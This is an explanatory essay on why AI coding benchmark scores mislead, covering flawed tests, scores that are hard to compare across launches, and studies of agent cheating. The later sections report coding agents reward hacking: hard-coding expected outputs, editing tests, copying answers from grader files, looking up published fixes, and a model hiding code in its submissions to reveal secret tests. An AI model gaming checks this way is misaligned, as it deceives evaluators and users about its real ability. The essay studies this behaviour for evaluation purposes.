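In practice, versions differ in quality as well as luck, so picking the top scorer is a sensible way to find a good one. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the top scorer of ten will appear about 3.4 points better than the average version, but only 0.7 points of that will be real. Publishing the score that decided the choice therefore overstates the version's quality. A developer could avoid most of this bias by testing the chosen version again, preferably on new tasks, and publishing the new score.

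Luck of this size matters for small gaps between models, but it can't explain large ones. For example, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports scores on another coding benchmark of 65.5% for Fable 5 and 45.3% for Opus 4.8, each plus or minus about six points.

### Four launches in one week

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models within a week in early September 2026 and published their scores on DeepSWE. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, lists 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3. The top three are within 1.7 points, which is about what a developer would gain by picking the best of three equally good versions in the example above. This doesn't show that any of the developers did so, but a buyer can learn very little from the order of those three models.

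Marie's main objection is that the four scores don't come from a single experiment. Each company tests its own model, then fills in much of the comparison table with scores from leaderboards or from its rivals' announcements. This is fine if the conditions match, but a company may give its new model the latest harness and the highest effort setting while listing older results from other setups for its rivals.

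Meta has at least tried to be fair to its competitors. Its *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* says that, for the first Muse Spark, Meta used rivals' own published scores on coding and agent benchmarks and tested their models itself only as a fallback. On other benchmarks, it used the higher of the rival's published score and its own measurement. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) points out that Meta ran Muse Spark 1.3 on DeepSWE with the same simple harness that the public leaderboard uses for every model. That makes the comparison more like-for-like than most, though Meta didn't publish a margin of error for its score.

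Other results from that week are much harder to compare. On AutomationBench, which tests agents on business tasks, Claude Opus 5 scores 26.9% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and 50.3% in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 18.1% in OpenAI's table and 46.7% in Meta's. Meta reports 49.6% for Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI reports 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, but a buyer can't conclude from these scores that Muse Spark is better at this work. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both score about twice as high or more in Meta's setup, so Astra might well have beaten Muse Spark under the same conditions.

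Differences between reported scores can come from the version of the benchmark, the time limit, the tools, the prompts or the way the harness handles errors. For Gemini's scores on SWE-Bench Pro, Google (2026) averaged five runs, which reduces the effect of luck, but used an internal version of its own harness. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* reports a score of 90.8% for the model, while IntuitionLabs cites 81.3% from the independent tester Vals AI. IntuitionLabs took that figure from a website that collects scores, so the figure is weaker evidence than a report from Vals AI would be.

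OpenAI discloses some of its choices in footnotes. For each model, it reports the highest score reached at any effort setting. On FrontierCode, another coding benchmark, it also gave Astra an extra instruction to follow the project's conventions, reuse existing utilities and produce "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI says that the text resembles part of the instructions in its own coding product and that nobody optimised it for the test. The added instruction may well make the score better reflect what OpenAI's customers experience. But Astra scored 64.5% with the instruction and its predecessor scored 60.6% without it, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the model.

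A published score may also belong to a version of a model that customers can't use. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* notes that Meta's 75.4% came from a "max" setting the company was still withholding for safety testing. Independent testing doesn't always solve the problem. When outside groups tested Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

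Using the same harness for every model would make scores easier to compare, but it could disadvantage a model trained for a different one. Muse Spark's score in Muse Code is the relevant one for a company that plans to use Muse Code. Scores from a shared harness are probably a better guide for a company that wants to put several models into its own software.

### Tests that only the company can run

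Companies also publish scores on their own benchmarks. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's "Expert-SWE", on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. The announcement did not include results for other companies' models or describe how OpenAI had chosen or checked the tasks. Anthropic similarly compared Claude Opus 4.7 only with its own previous model on an internal coding test. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports that a specialised version of the model found more than 70% of the security flaws in an internal test covering 20 programming languages.

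Models are less likely to have seen the answers to private tests, and a company can base the tasks on what its customers do. But outsiders can't check whether the tasks are sound, whether the company trained on similar ones, or whether it ran five internal tests and published only the most flattering result. A company's results are more believable when they favour a competitor. On Meta's internal test of how well agents follow instructions, for example, its own Muse Spark 1.3 scored 57.8, behind Opus 5 at 59.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5.

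### Does preparation spoil the ranking?

Practice can reveal ability that a test would otherwise miss. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiment, some older models went from guessing to answering much better after a little training, so they probably knew more than their first scores suggested. Wang and Heckel found the same on a test of medical diagnosis, where models did poorly at first but became about as accurate as human doctors after practising the task. A coding agent likewise has to learn how to search a codebase, run tests and submit a patch before it can use its knowledge of programming. Training on benchmark-like tasks teaches these skills, which agents also need when they work for customers.

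Image recognition also offers some reassuring evidence, because years of choosing models by their scores on the same photographs, from a collection called ImageNet, did surprisingly little damage to the ranking. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new sets of test photographs and ran existing models on them. On one set, the 11 best models lost only 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points, and none moved more than one place in the ranking. Scores fell further on other sets, but the paper attributes this mainly to harder images, not to years of reusing the original test.

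This result applies only partly to coding agents. It suggests that reusing a benchmark to choose between models is less harmful than feared, at least when the differences between them are large. But the ImageNet models had mostly learned from the same public training photographs, while each AI company chooses its own training data, builds its own practice tasks and often tunes its own harness. The test-specific gain in the earlier formula therefore probably varies more between companies than it did between ImageNet models, and that variation makes a ranking unreliable.

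Rankings of coding agents can certainly change a lot from one test to another. These are two rows from OpenAI's September table, rearranged by DeepSWE score:

| Model | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.8% | 19.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 37.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.9% | 44.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | 55.8% |

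Gemini 3.8 Flash is almost level with the leader on DeepSWE but far behind every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Fable 5.1 is last on DeepSWE and second on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The two benchmarks contain different kinds of work, so the models may have different strengths. Uneven preparation or different setups could produce the same pattern, and the published scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right. A fairer test would follow the ImageNet study by writing new tasks with the same procedure as the old ones, running every model on both sets under the same conditions, and seeing which models' scores drop the most.

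## When the tests pass, is the program correct?

Leaked answers and heavy preparation can raise a score even when the grader works perfectly, but the grader can also be wrong. Tests can accept a wrong solution (a false pass), which makes the score too high, or reject a correct one (a false fail), which makes it too low. Researchers have found both errors in the coding benchmarks they have checked closely.

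### Why tests make both mistakes

The lookup table for Roman numerals passed because no test checked the inputs it got wrong. Adding tests can't remove this problem completely, since even a function that adds two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs.

False fails happen because a test has to be specific. It calls a function by a certain name, passes the inputs in a certain order and often compares the output with an exact piece of text. If the task description leaves such details open, a programmer can choose differently and still do what the user asked. For example, a test that calls `to_roman` will fail a correct Roman numeral converter named `int_to_roman`.

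One failed test usually fails the whole task, so adding a test can turn a pass into a fail but never the reverse. The added test may catch a wrong solution or reject a correct one.

The effect on a score depends on how good the model is. Let p be the share of tasks that a model really solves, f the share of its right solutions that the tests reject, and q the share of its wrong solutions that they accept. The score is then

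s = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)q

With made-up values of 10% for f and 20% for q, this gives:

| Tasks really solved | Score |
|---|---|
| 20% | 34% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 67% | 67% |
| 95% | 86.5% |

These tests overrate weak models and underrate strong ones. They also shrink the differences between models, since ten points of real improvement add only seven points to the score. Real error rates vary between tasks and models, but the general pattern matters now that the leading models solve most of the tasks in older benchmarks.

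### What happens when researchers add tests

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) found many incorrect programs that passed the tests in HumanEval, an early set of short Python exercises. One exercise asks for the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program sorted the shared elements but then put them into a Python set, which doesn't keep its contents in order. The program passed because the numbers 2, 3 and 4 happen to come out in order, but 1, 6 and 8 come out as 8, 1, 6.

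Liu and colleagues built a tool called EvalPlus to catch such errors. ChatGPT wrote about 30 awkward inputs for each exercise, and a program then varied them, for example by adding 1 to a number or dropping an item from a list. EvalPlus ran every model's code on these inputs and compared the output with that of a reference solution. The average number of tests per exercise rose from about 10 to 764, and GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. Two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests scored higher than it on the expanded set.

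The reference solutions to 18 of the 164 exercises also had errors. One function for checking dates rejected the 31st of every month because its programmer had left out some brackets, and none of the original tests caught the mistake.

SWE-bench is harder to extend in this way because its tasks involve whole projects, but the simplest improvement is to run the existing tests that the benchmark skips. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) did this in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, running all of each project's existing tests on three agents' passing patches from SWE-bench Verified. On average, 7.8% of those patches failed the fuller set of tests, and the agents' scores fell by 3.8 to 5.2 points.

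They then looked for errors that even the full set of tests missed. Their tool, PatchDiff, gives a language model the agent's patch and the gold patch and prompts it to write a test that one passes and the other fails. It found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. In one case, SymPy wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when someone created a point at (1, 2) with automatic evaluation switched off. The gold patch fixed the faulty check. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but also let SymPy accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

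A patch that behaves differently from the gold patch isn't necessarily wrong, though. When Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these patches by hand, they judged 22 certainly wrong and four right. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issue didn't specify the correct behavior where the two patches differed. Counting only the certain errors, they estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by about 6.4 points. Counting every undecided patch as wrong would raise the 11% to about 31%, but it would be unfair to fail a patch for missing a requirement that the issue didn't include.

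In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests, then reviewed by hand each case where an agent's patch and the gold patch gave different results. They found 26 SWE-bench Verified tasks with inadequate tests, and 92 of the 584 passing patches for those tasks were wrong. They also found bugs in the program that reads the test results. It sometimes recorded a message such as "Tests altering of the primary key" as a test's name instead of the real one. Correcting these bugs exposed 79 wrong patches that had counted as passes.

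The top two agents on the leaderboard had scored 55.0% and 54.2%, and both dropped to 53.6%. Eleven of the 45 agents changed rank.

A newer method found far more errors. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write tests for the code that each fix affects. GPT-5 also wrote plausible but incorrect patches, along with tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. The second-place agent took the lead, although its score also fell, from 77.4% to 65.4%.

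| Method | Which passing patches count as wrong | Share of passing patches | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | Those that fail its added tests | 1% | 0.7 points |
| PatchDiff | Those that people judged certainly wrong (estimate) | 11% | 6.4 points |
| SWE-ABS | Those that fail its added tests | 20% | 14.6 points |

The UTBoost and SWE-ABS rows cover the same 11,041 patches, so the difference between them comes entirely from the tests. PatchDiff's row comes from three older agents. A tool that finds more failures may be better at finding errors, or it may be stricter than the task justifies. Yu, Cao and colleagues checked for excessive strictness and found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were tied to details of the gold patch. They corrected those tests before calculating the results above. Leaving them out instead reduces the average drop to 11.2 points.

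The reported false-fail rate of 10.6% (53 tasks) is the share of tasks with flawed new tests, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out. The share of correct patches that the tests reject would be more useful, but nobody has measured it for SWE-ABS.

Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. One Django issue involved changing how Django passes the database password to PostgreSQL, a database program. The gold patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches skip this step, so they work for ordinary passwords but crash if the password is stored as a number. All 25 fail the added test. The mistake is real, but many users would never run into it. PatchDiff's 6.4 points are probably the safest estimate of how much false passes inflated scores in 2025, and SWE-ABS shows how much further stricter tests could lower those scores.

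Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. When Yu, Cao and colleagues applied their method to 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where agents' scores were much lower, those scores fell by an average of 16.5 points.

### Tests that reject good code

These studies started with patches that had passed, so they looked mainly for false passes. By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined failures to find out whether the slow progress was due to the models or the tasks.

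OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and required details of one particular solution. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features the description never mentioned. The other 5.1% had different problems.

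OpenAI's example of a narrow test comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The issue is a request for Pylint's diagram tool to use type hints, which are notes in the code that mark a value as text, for example. The person who fixed this happened to write a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, but the function isn't mentioned in the issue. If another programmer adds the feature without a function of that name, the tests fail with an import error before checking any diagram.

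The example of a wide test comes from SymPy, whose function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. In the reported issue, the function misses the answer x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For instance, 0 should be an answer for a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17, because both 0⁵ and 289 are divisible by 17. The original pull request also fixed two other issues with the function, but the benchmark's description leaves those out. OpenAI's models often fixed the described bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

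The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose those tasks because a model had trouble with them, which makes unfair tests much more likely. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. A model that failed all 82 but solved every other task would score 83.6%, so the best score of 80.9% was already close to the maximum for a model that couldn't guess or remember the hidden requirements. The audit also provides little evidence about false passes, because nobody reviewed the tasks that o3 solved every time.

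Overly strict tests lower the scores of models that solve tasks honestly, but they can raise a model's ranking if it has memorized the original fixes. Suppose that 16 of every 100 tasks are unfair because they have hidden requirements. Model A solves 90% of the fair tasks and none of the unfair ones, so it scores 75.6%. Model B solves only 85% of the fair tasks but solves half of the unfair ones from memory, so it scores 79.4% and ranks higher despite being worse at programming. OpenAI found evidence of this advantage in GPT-5.2, which apparently recalled the option name `edit_only` from Django's release notes.

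### A recommendation and its retraction

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI recommended that other developers join it in dropping SWE-bench Verified and use SWE-Bench Pro until better tests became available. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Each has a human-written list of requirements meant to prevent the kind of guessing needed in the Pylint task.

The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026), urged people not to switch. It reports an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from Anthropic's Claude, which found that many of the tests barely checked the required feature. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation but no email address, yet both relevant tests supply an email address.

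Another task came from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. The original programmer had mistakenly made the condition "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of". The benchmark uses the tests from that version, before anyone had noticed the mistake. One test checks whether 3 "is not one of" 5, 3.14159 and 4. The correct answer is true, but the test requires false. To pass, an agent has to repeat the original mistake instead of doing what the description asks.

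In mid-June, the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents because some models had been copying fixes from the version history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the change raised Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, past Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

In July, OpenAI published its own audit of SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and classified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about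 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

The audit found tests that were too strict or checked too little, and descriptions that left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour. The Decoder gives an example from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, in which the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two. The two groups of reviewers disagreed most about tests that checked too little. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and the researcher. It may be harder to notice what a test leaves out than an unreasonable requirement.

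The audit called 30% of the tasks broken, but models can still pass some of them. A model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, even if it passed all the others. Some of the broken tasks have weak tests, which make them easier to pass. Models may also have guessed the missing requirements, remembered the fixes or looked them up. Because some faults raise scores and others lower them, the 30% figure can't be used to correct a published score.

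This time, OpenAI called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically for testing models, instead of naming a successor. But tasks written from scratch can still be ambiguous. *TestJack* (2026) examined DeepSWE, whose creators wrote and reviewed their own task descriptions, and judged 29 of the 113 descriptions to be incomplete. An incomplete description doesn't always lead to a false fail. In one of these tasks, the official tests check only a case where both readings of the description give the same result, so a solution based on either reading passes.

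### Scores after a repair

People also tried to repair SWE-Bench Pro. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), one project revised 102 of the benchmark's tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, went further in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They hired 23 engineers, who spent 404 hours checking the tasks that AI reviewers had flagged. If a description left something out, an engineer added it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, then wrote a solution from the new description. The change was kept only if this solution passed the hidden tests.

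They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the benchmark. This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because 223 of the repairs changed only the grading files, for example to stop the grader from running a whole project's tests and running out of memory.

Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 remaining tasks (99.4%). One task that no system had solved before was to write a program that lists the applications on a Mac, using the name of an application's folder if the application's own name is unreadable. Agents returned "Sample.app", but the test accepted only "Sample", and the description didn't include an instruction to remove the ending. Once that instruction was added, all five systems that the researchers tried solved the task. These results are good evidence that many of the earlier failures were false fails.

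It is weaker evidence that all of the 99.4% are correct solutions. The engineers discarded 33 tasks because the tests checked too little, including one whose tests would pass a storage feature that never stored anything. But they wrote almost no new tests for the tasks they kept. Yu, Cao and colleagues' results on the original SWE-Bench Pro suggest that stricter tests would reject some of the patches that now pass. Dan and colleagues blocked agents from looking up fixes but acknowledge that models may still have memorized them.

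### Testing whether features work together

Benchmarks made of small fixes mostly test one change at a time. A user who asks an agent for a whole program also needs its parts to work together. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do, using 30 tasks that start almost from nothing. The smallest task is a program that reads JSON, a common data format, and its reference solution has about 1,500 lines. The largest is the core of an operating system, with about 110,000 lines.

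For each task, the agent gets a written specification, a skeleton of the program and a set of visible tests. It can run these tests as often as it likes within its budget and revise its code. Each visible test checks one feature. The researchers then run a second set of tests that the agent has never seen. These held-out tests combine the same features in the way a real user might, and they add no requirements that aren't in the specification. The result is a gap:

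gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

One of the tasks is to build a database that understands SQL, the standard language for questions about data in tables. The visible tests check separately whether the database can select columns, join two tables, sort rows into groups, and filter those groups. A held-out test might use all four features in one query, such as this:

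```sql
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees
JOIN departments ON employees.dept_id = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 10;
```

The query lists every department with more than ten employees. To answer it, the database has to join the table of employees to the table of departments, group the combined rows by department name, and keep only the groups with more than ten rows. Agents often wrote separate code for each feature. The grouping code worked on a single table but couldn't find columns that a join had added, such as `departments.name`. One such database passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out tests.

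Zhao and colleagues ran the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode about 2,000 times in total, using several open models with OpenCode. Nearly all of the agents passed almost every visible test, so those scores were of very little use for judging which program was better. Scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code scored on average 43 to 48 points lower on these than on the visible tests, depending on the setup for repeated attempts. Giving agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap.

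Larger programs had larger gaps. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those with reference solutions over 25,000 lines. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the gap grows by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution, which would be about 50 points from the smallest task to the largest.

This estimate is for the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, so the typical gap may grow at a different rate. The abstract gives the increase as 28 points without mentioning the percentile. Program size also accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R-squared = 0.21). Some small programs have features that interact in complicated ways, and some large ones divide into independent parts.

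Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, tended to have smaller gaps, though even the strongest models had some gap. A team that switched to a cheaper model could therefore still pass all its visible tests but get a much worse program.

### Is the whole gap reward hacking?

Zhao and colleagues call this measure the "reward hacking gap". Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the test's designer did not intend, and some of the programs clearly did this. One program that was supposed to be a compiler for the programming language C was a 2,900-line table of the correct outputs for the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the held-out ones. But the researchers found that such deliberate tricks were rare, and they acknowledge that the SQL database wasn't one. Far more often, the agent had built real features that didn't work together.

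A gap between visible and held-out test scores can appear without any gaming. Suppose an agent honestly fixes its program until every visible test passes, but each feature still has a 10% chance of failing when someone uses it in a new combination. If these failures are independent, a held-out test that combines four features will pass 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time, giving a gap of 34 points. With eight features, the pass rate falls to 43% and the gap grows to 57 points. Larger programs tend to have more features that can interact, which would explain their larger gaps. Weaker models would have larger gaps simply because they make more mistakes.

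The strongest reason to doubt the label comes from Zhao and colleagues' own case study. Claude Opus 4.6 had built a C compiler under human supervision in an unrelated project. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points, even though nobody had used the visible tests to develop it. It handled over 97% of the valid programs that combine several features. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice. Its developers had relied on a large collection of valid C programs, which couldn't reveal this weakness. The result shows that a program can fail in ways its tests don't cover, but it isn't evidence that anyone gamed SpecBench.

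The gap alone can also mislead, because a poor program can have a small one. Before the lookup table appeared, the same run had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, a gap of only ten points. A program that does nothing would have no gap at all. For a user, the held-out score is the better guide to quality, and the gap shows how far the visible score overstates it.

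A third set of tests could help separate the causes. Like the visible tests, it would check single features, but it would be hidden from the agent. A program that fits only the visible examples would do badly on both hidden sets. A program with sound but poorly connected features would pass the hidden single-feature tests and fail the ones that combine features.

Zhao and colleagues let agents see some tests that combine features. On the SQL task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could connect the features when the visible tests checked for it. On the C compiler task, however, the gap grew by 25 points.

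## Do coding agents cheat on their tests?

Most of the broken programs in SpecBench were genuine attempts that failed, but the table of compiler outputs was useful only for passing the visible tests. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. Coding agents mostly do this by hard-coding the expected outputs, altering the tests or the program that runs them, or extracting hidden answers.

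The word "cheat" suggests dishonesty, but an agent may have misunderstood the task. NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, argues that the agent's reason makes no difference to the measurement. If a solution violates the evaluator's intent, the score may not predict how the model performs elsewhere, and models that follow the intended rules are at a disadvantage. That is a sensible rule for judging scores, but a user would still want to know whether an agent had misread a vague request or ignored a clear prohibition.

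### Tests that no honest program can pass

It can be hard to tell a cheat from a clumsy solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making the tests contradict the instructions. Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but a test requires it to reject 7. A correct function fails that test, so any agent that passes must have broken the instructions.

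The researchers altered 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard contest puzzles from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. They made two versions of each task, one with a single expected answer changed and one with an added test that contradicted an existing one. The agents could read and edit the tests, but were told to leave them alone and to stop and explain if they found a flaw.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9% of the contest puzzles with a changed answer.

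Ordinary tasks can be passed honestly, so these figures don't mean that three-quarters of GPT-5's passes on them were fake. The setup also made cheating easier than it is on SWE-bench, which hides its tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid their tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss. Agents could no longer edit the tests, but they could still write code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

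Some of the cheating was also fairly harmless. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, Claude models cheated mainly by editing the tests. An agent that corrects a wrong test disobeys a clear instruction, but it may leave the user with correct code, which is better than a function that rejects 7. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including writing special cases into the program itself.

### Cheating when an honest solution exists

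*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) also used hard LiveCodeBench puzzles but left the tests unchanged. Agents had ten minutes per puzzle and could read or edit the test files. The researchers looked for cheating with held-out tests, AI judges and a check for edited files, then reviewed the suspicious cases by hand.

Cheating was rare on the 145 puzzles with clear requirements. Codex with GPT-5 hard-coded answers once, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4 did so three times. Gemini CLI changed the testing program once, although its solution was correct. Claude Code also submitted 30 partial solutions, such as programs that solved small inputs properly but returned a fixed guess for large ones. Gabor and colleagues counted these as undesirable but not reward hacking, since a partial solution can be an agent's best effort.

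In the other nine puzzles, the tests were faulty or accepted only one of several valid answers. Codex cheated on four of them, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine puzzles are too few to estimate a precise rate, but the difference from one to three cases in 145 is too large to be luck.

Longer tasks give agents more opportunities to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step jobs such as building a data pipeline, searching a large log and speeding up a program. Every job could be solved honestly, but the test environment had the kinds of weaknesses that Thaman considers common in public benchmarks. In one run, o3 copied its answers from a file belonging to the grader instead of searching the log. Automatic rules flagged such behaviour. When Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand, three were false alarms.

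Thaman then made the jobs harder, with more data and tighter limits, but left the shortcuts as they were. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Jobs solved | Cheating, standard jobs | Cheating, harder jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
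| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

The rate rose for all 13 models. The increases for the two Claude models are small enough to be due to chance, but the overall pattern is not. When Thaman closed off most of the shortcuts in a separate comparison, cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of jobs solved barely changed (83.2% and 82.8%), so the agents could apparently have done most of this work without cheating.

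These models are now at least a year old. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested nine newer models on 20 difficult tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel. Gui had blocked the internet and removed later changes from the version history, so there was no answer to find, but nearly all of the models still searched for one. At least one model did so on 18 of the 20 tasks, and more models tended to search on the harder tasks.

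Gui's definition of cheating is broad enough to include some searches through installed software that an engineer might do for ordinary reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 made no attempts that Gui considered cheating, and Gui concludes that recent Claude models have overcome the problem. That seems too optimistic, because Cursor's audit found the same model retrieving published fixes on more than half of its SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The setup may explain the difference, since Gui's agents had no web access and could read the code but not change it.

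### Does it help to ask?

METR tried simply asking in 2025. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results:

| Added to the prompt | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to stick to the approach that the task's creator probably had in mind | 95% |
| "Please do not cheat" | 80% |
| The same request, with "reward hack" in place of "cheat" | 70% |
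| An explanation that the work would help Alzheimer's research, and a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

Every figure is a multiple of 5%, which would fit 20 runs per prompt. If that was the sample size, no request changed the outcome of more than three runs, which could easily be chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that asking for the intended method makes cheating worse, though it does show that a polite request was far from enough to stop it.

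The wording of the prompt mattered much more in ImpossibleBench. The loosest prompt told the agent to pass all the tests, while the strictest told it to stop and report a flawed test. On the contest puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with the loosest prompt and 1% with the strictest. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. Part of GPT-5's 92% came from following the instruction to pass all the tests at the expense of another instruction.

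On the harder SWE-bench tasks, letting agents end a task by asking for a human also reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The instruction "Please do not cheat" may have had so little effect because it gives an agent no acceptable alternative when it gets stuck. The models and tasks also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation.

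### Three time horizons for one model

A little cheating changes scores only slightly on most benchmarks. METR found cheating in 18 of 789 runs (2.3%) when it tested GPT-5 in 2025, according to Gabor and colleagues. Counting all of them as successes would have raised the overall success rate by only 2.3 percentage points.

GPT-5.6 Sol was much harder to measure because it cheated so often. METR's main result for a model is its 50% time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on such tasks more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate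 submissions that revealed information about the secret tests.

The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

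To see how the estimates can differ so much, suppose a model solves four of ten long tasks honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating counts as failure, 57% (four out of seven) if those runs are left out, and 70% if they count as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so it is shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two. METR has few tasks this long, so the estimate can rise sharply under those two rules.

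METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that estimate has a very wide confidence interval. The usual rule gives the most believable figure, but it treats the model as unable to solve any task on which it cheated. This probably makes the figure too low, since Cursor's results suggest that Opus 4.8 could have solved about three-quarters of the tasks on which it looked up the fix. Any cheating that METR missed would inflate the estimate.

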